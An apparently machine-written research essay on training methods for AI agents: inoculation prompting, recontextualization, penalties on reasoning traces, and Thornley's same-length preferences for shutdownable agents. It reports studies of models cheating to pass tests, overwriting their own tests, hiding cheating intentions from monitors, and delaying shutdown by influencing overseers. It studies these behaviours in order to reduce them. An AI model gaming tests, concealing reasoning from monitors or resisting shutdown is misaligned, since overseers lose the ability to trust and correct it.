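With $s=0.6$, the model should refuse if it estimates the chance that the problem is solvable at below 62.5%. With $s=0.1$, it should refuse even if its estimate is 90%. An agent trained with the same reward could learn to report a block whenever the work is hard. Giving a smaller reward for a report than for finished work would help, but if the reward for a report is too small, the agent has a reason to continue even when it is really blocked. The developer also has to know which tasks are truly blocked, which is easy only when the developer set up the block.

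In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt. This is easy to do, but the model's honesty then depends on whether the person writing the prompt includes it.

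### Changing the prompt

In supervised fine-tuning, the average update to a thought is $f-p$, where $f$ is the thought's share of the examples and $p$ is its probability under the training prompt. Honest examples probably backfired in the perfect-labels experiment because deleting the prompt lowered $p$, which raised $f-p$.

Recontextualization can turn the same effect into a remedy. *Conditional misalignment* describes how Azarbal and colleagues sample responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on those responses paired with a prompt that permits it. Suppose 10% of the sampled responses contain a thought about cheating, and the model would write that thought 50% of the time under the permissive prompt. The nudge is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, so the thought becomes rarer even under that prompt. A developer could try the same with blocked agents by collecting honest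 reports under an instruction to report blocks, then training on them without the instruction.

Inoculation prompting asks for the bad behaviour during training and removes the request afterwards. If the request already makes the behaviour likely, $p$ is close to $f$ and training changes the model little. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model only on programs that cheated to pass a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt.

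Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to draw out the behaviour, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests. Wording can matter too. In Wichers and colleagues' experiment on agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

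Results from reinforcement learning conflict. *Countdown-Code* reports that two models cheated almost 100% of the time in training, when a line in the prompt pointed to the loophole, and almost never after the line was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much weaker protection when Qwen3-4B could overwrite its own tests. They also tried their own method, persona-preserving regularization, which trains the model under a programming prompt while penalizing changes in how it responds without a system prompt.

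| Training method | Cheating, programming prompt | Cheating, prompt forbidding it | Correct solutions, programming prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

The accuracy figures vary by several points between runs, but the difference in cheating is clear. Zhao and colleagues think their penalty keeps the model from trying the cheat often enough for reward to reinforce it. That approach suits a cheat the model almost never used before training. But the thought "There may be another way" is already common before training, so a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point would probably preserve it.

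Anthropic has had more encouraging results. *Conditional misalignment* reports that the company found inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production reinforcement learning, and that it has begun using the method to train Claude. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones, so this figure doesn't measure how much the model still cheated.

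The main drawback is that the behaviour may remain and return when a prompt cues it. *Conditional misalignment* describes training GPT-4.1 on innocent-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format of the training questions, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs. But when the researchers put the prompt back, the rate rose to almost 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of responses. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect in a model trained to write insecure code, where the system prompt "You write secure code" triggered some of the model's broader misbehaviour.

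This would be a problem for arguments about stopping. Suppose a developer inoculates with "never stop until the job is done", and an operator later writes "stop when we ask you to". Because the wording is similar, the operator's instruction might bring back the arguments that the inoculation was meant to prevent, though nobody has tested this.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method that adds a label to the prompt naming the kind of evaluation, so the model can learn how its behaviour should differ between weak and strong oversight. The method has had only two small trials. Teaching a model to attend to such labels seems risky, because the late o3 checkpoint's honesty already depended heavily on what it believed graders rewarded.

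### Penalizing the reasoning

A developer could instead lower the reward whenever an unwanted argument appears in the trace. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalized for revealing an intention to cheat can learn to leave the intention out and keep cheating.

For example, when reporting earns no reward, the blocked agent's average reward is 0.18 with the thought "there may be another way" and 0.10 without it. A penalty of 0.10 for writing the thought lowers the average with it to 0.08, so the thought becomes rarer. If the thought disappeared and nothing else changed, the agent would continue 50% of the time instead of 62%, which would look like a modest success. But continuing still earns 0.2 on average and stopping earns nothing, so training keeps making the agent more likely to continue without the thought, until it always continues and never writes why. A reward of more than 0.2 for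 reporting would avoid this.

Later results are mixed. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes previous findings as inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes traces less useful to monitors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites work in which training against a monitor could produce either honesty or concealment aimed at that monitor. One possible reason for the difference, based on the calculation, is that concealment should be more likely when the hidden behaviour still earns reward.

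Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitors' ability to learn from traces, including in models trained under direct pressure from a monitor. The method used no feedback from a monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to evade. A more informative trace makes an argument for continuing easier to find, but doesn't make the agent less likely to act on it.

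Companies can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research had earlier credited OpenAI with seemingly preventing this. OpenAI showed its analysis to outsiders before publishing it and, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, revised it to address their most important criticisms.

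Rewarding good behaviour may not avoid the problem either, since OpenAI couldn't rule out that safety training had merely taught o3 not to mention graders in its reasoning trace.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proposes changing agents' preferences. The proposal responds to Thornley's own theorem, which Thorstad summarizes. Under six assumptions about rational choice, agents will choose to prevent shutdown if they expect to do more good by staying in operation, and to cause it if they expect to do better by being shut down.

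The theorem also requires that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) drop this requirement in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They want an agent with preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The invoice agent would prefer copying 300 invoices by six o'clock to copying 200 by six. It would have no preference between either of those runs and any run that ended at four.

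By "no preference", Thornley and colleagues mean that the agent chooses at random. This sounds dangerous, since an agent might then toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. They reply that real actions only change the probabilities of different run lengths, and that a competent agent with these preferences won't pay to change them. For example:

| Action | Chance of a long run | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score |
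|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the off switch alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Spend effort disabling it | 90% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score disables the switch. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is and adds up the scores for each length. The total is 14 for leaving the switch alone and 12 for disabling it, so the agent leaves it alone. It behaves as if it couldn't influence when shutdown comes.

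To train such an agent, the researchers have it repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices. They reduce the reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. In a simple world where the agent collects coins, the reward on attempt $i$ is

$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the value of the coin the agent collects, $m$ is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $a$ is the number of times it has already chosen this length. The constant $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If $\lambda=0.9$ and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths three times in a row, the multiplier on its fourth attempt is 0.85 if it chooses the longer length again and 1.17 if it chooses the shorter one. Because the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then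 collect the most valuable coin it can in a run of that length. Thornley and colleagues prove this for any series of at least two attempts.

Their first agents learned to do this in small grids of squares, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many such grids and tested them on new ones. On average, the agents collected 74% of the maximum possible for the run length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents trained with an ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

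They also found that a small language model chose to delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer in 47% of cases after this training, compared with 91% after training with an ordinary reward. But with two options, a model that had only learned to choose at random would delay shutdown about 50% of the time. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the study, has a better test, in which delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each run length.

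| Model | Chance of choosing the longer run, before and after | Chance of paying to delay shutdown, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% → 48.7% | 62.0% → 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% → 50.2% | 41.8% → 22.7% |

Both models ended well below 50% on the second measure, so randomness alone doesn't explain the result. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for each length, which suggests it had learned a cruder rule than the intended one.

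The larger gap for reasoning models is that neither model wrote out any reasoning in these tests, which measured the probability of each labelled option. The results therefore don't show whether the effect of the training would last once a model had written several paragraphs about what would be lost by stopping.

Same-length preferences also leave some problems unsolved. A neutral agent still wants to do well within each run, so it has as much reason as before to get around a locked file. It might also create other agents that resist shutdown, if this helped enough in runs of every length. The researchers acknowledge this, but expect such attempts to be easy to notice because the agent wouldn't give up anything extra to hide them.

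### Would a habit of continuing undo it?

No experiment has combined training for same-length preferences with a habit of arguing for continuing, so the claims here rest on argument. A live derivation might do little harm. A neutral agent could correctly work out that stopping would leave 189 invoices uncopied and still not give anything up to prevent it, because it compares outcomes only between runs of the same length. A cached conclusion or cached derivation wouldn't depend on that comparison, so it could lead the agent to continue anyway.

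The order of training could matter because neutrality may be unusually easy for later training to wear away, at least on tasks that the model treats as similar. The push on a choice is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of making that choice. The push is largest at 50%, which is the probability that a neutral agent continues. If later tasks reward continuing and don't reward stopping, the push on an agent that continues half the time is about 25 times as large as on one that continues 99% of the time.

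Thornley's argument might still hold after a moderate drift, because it needs only a choice that remains meaningfully random. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises an agent's probability of choosing an option from 50% to 88%, but adding 5 raises it to 99.3%, which is hard to distinguish from a preference.

Putting the neutrality training last would avoid this erosion, but the earlier habit could persist in situations it didn't cover. *Conditional misalignment* reports that when Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks. The neutrality training for language models used short multiple-choice prompts, so a habit learned over hours of agent work might well persist after it.

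Earlier training can also change how widely later lessons spread. Zhao and colleagues taught models to mention goblins under the default prompt, then taught them to agree with users under other prompts. The goblin stage made the agreement spread more widely, narrowing the gap between the prompt used to teach it and other prompts from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on unrelated behaviours, so it gives a reason to test both orders of training but doesn't favour either.

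Mixing neutrality training with agent tasks that reward persistence might work better than doing either one first. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains models on coding tasks that reward cheating, and adds questions about the models' written principles to every step, at about a quarter of the sampled text. A control run adds ordinary chat requests instead, to separate the effect of the principles from that of extra training. A developer could use the same design for neutrality and persistence, and compare the mixture with both orders. The shutdown requests that Biyani and colleagues insert into recordings of real work would be a good test, if the models write out their reasoning before they choose.
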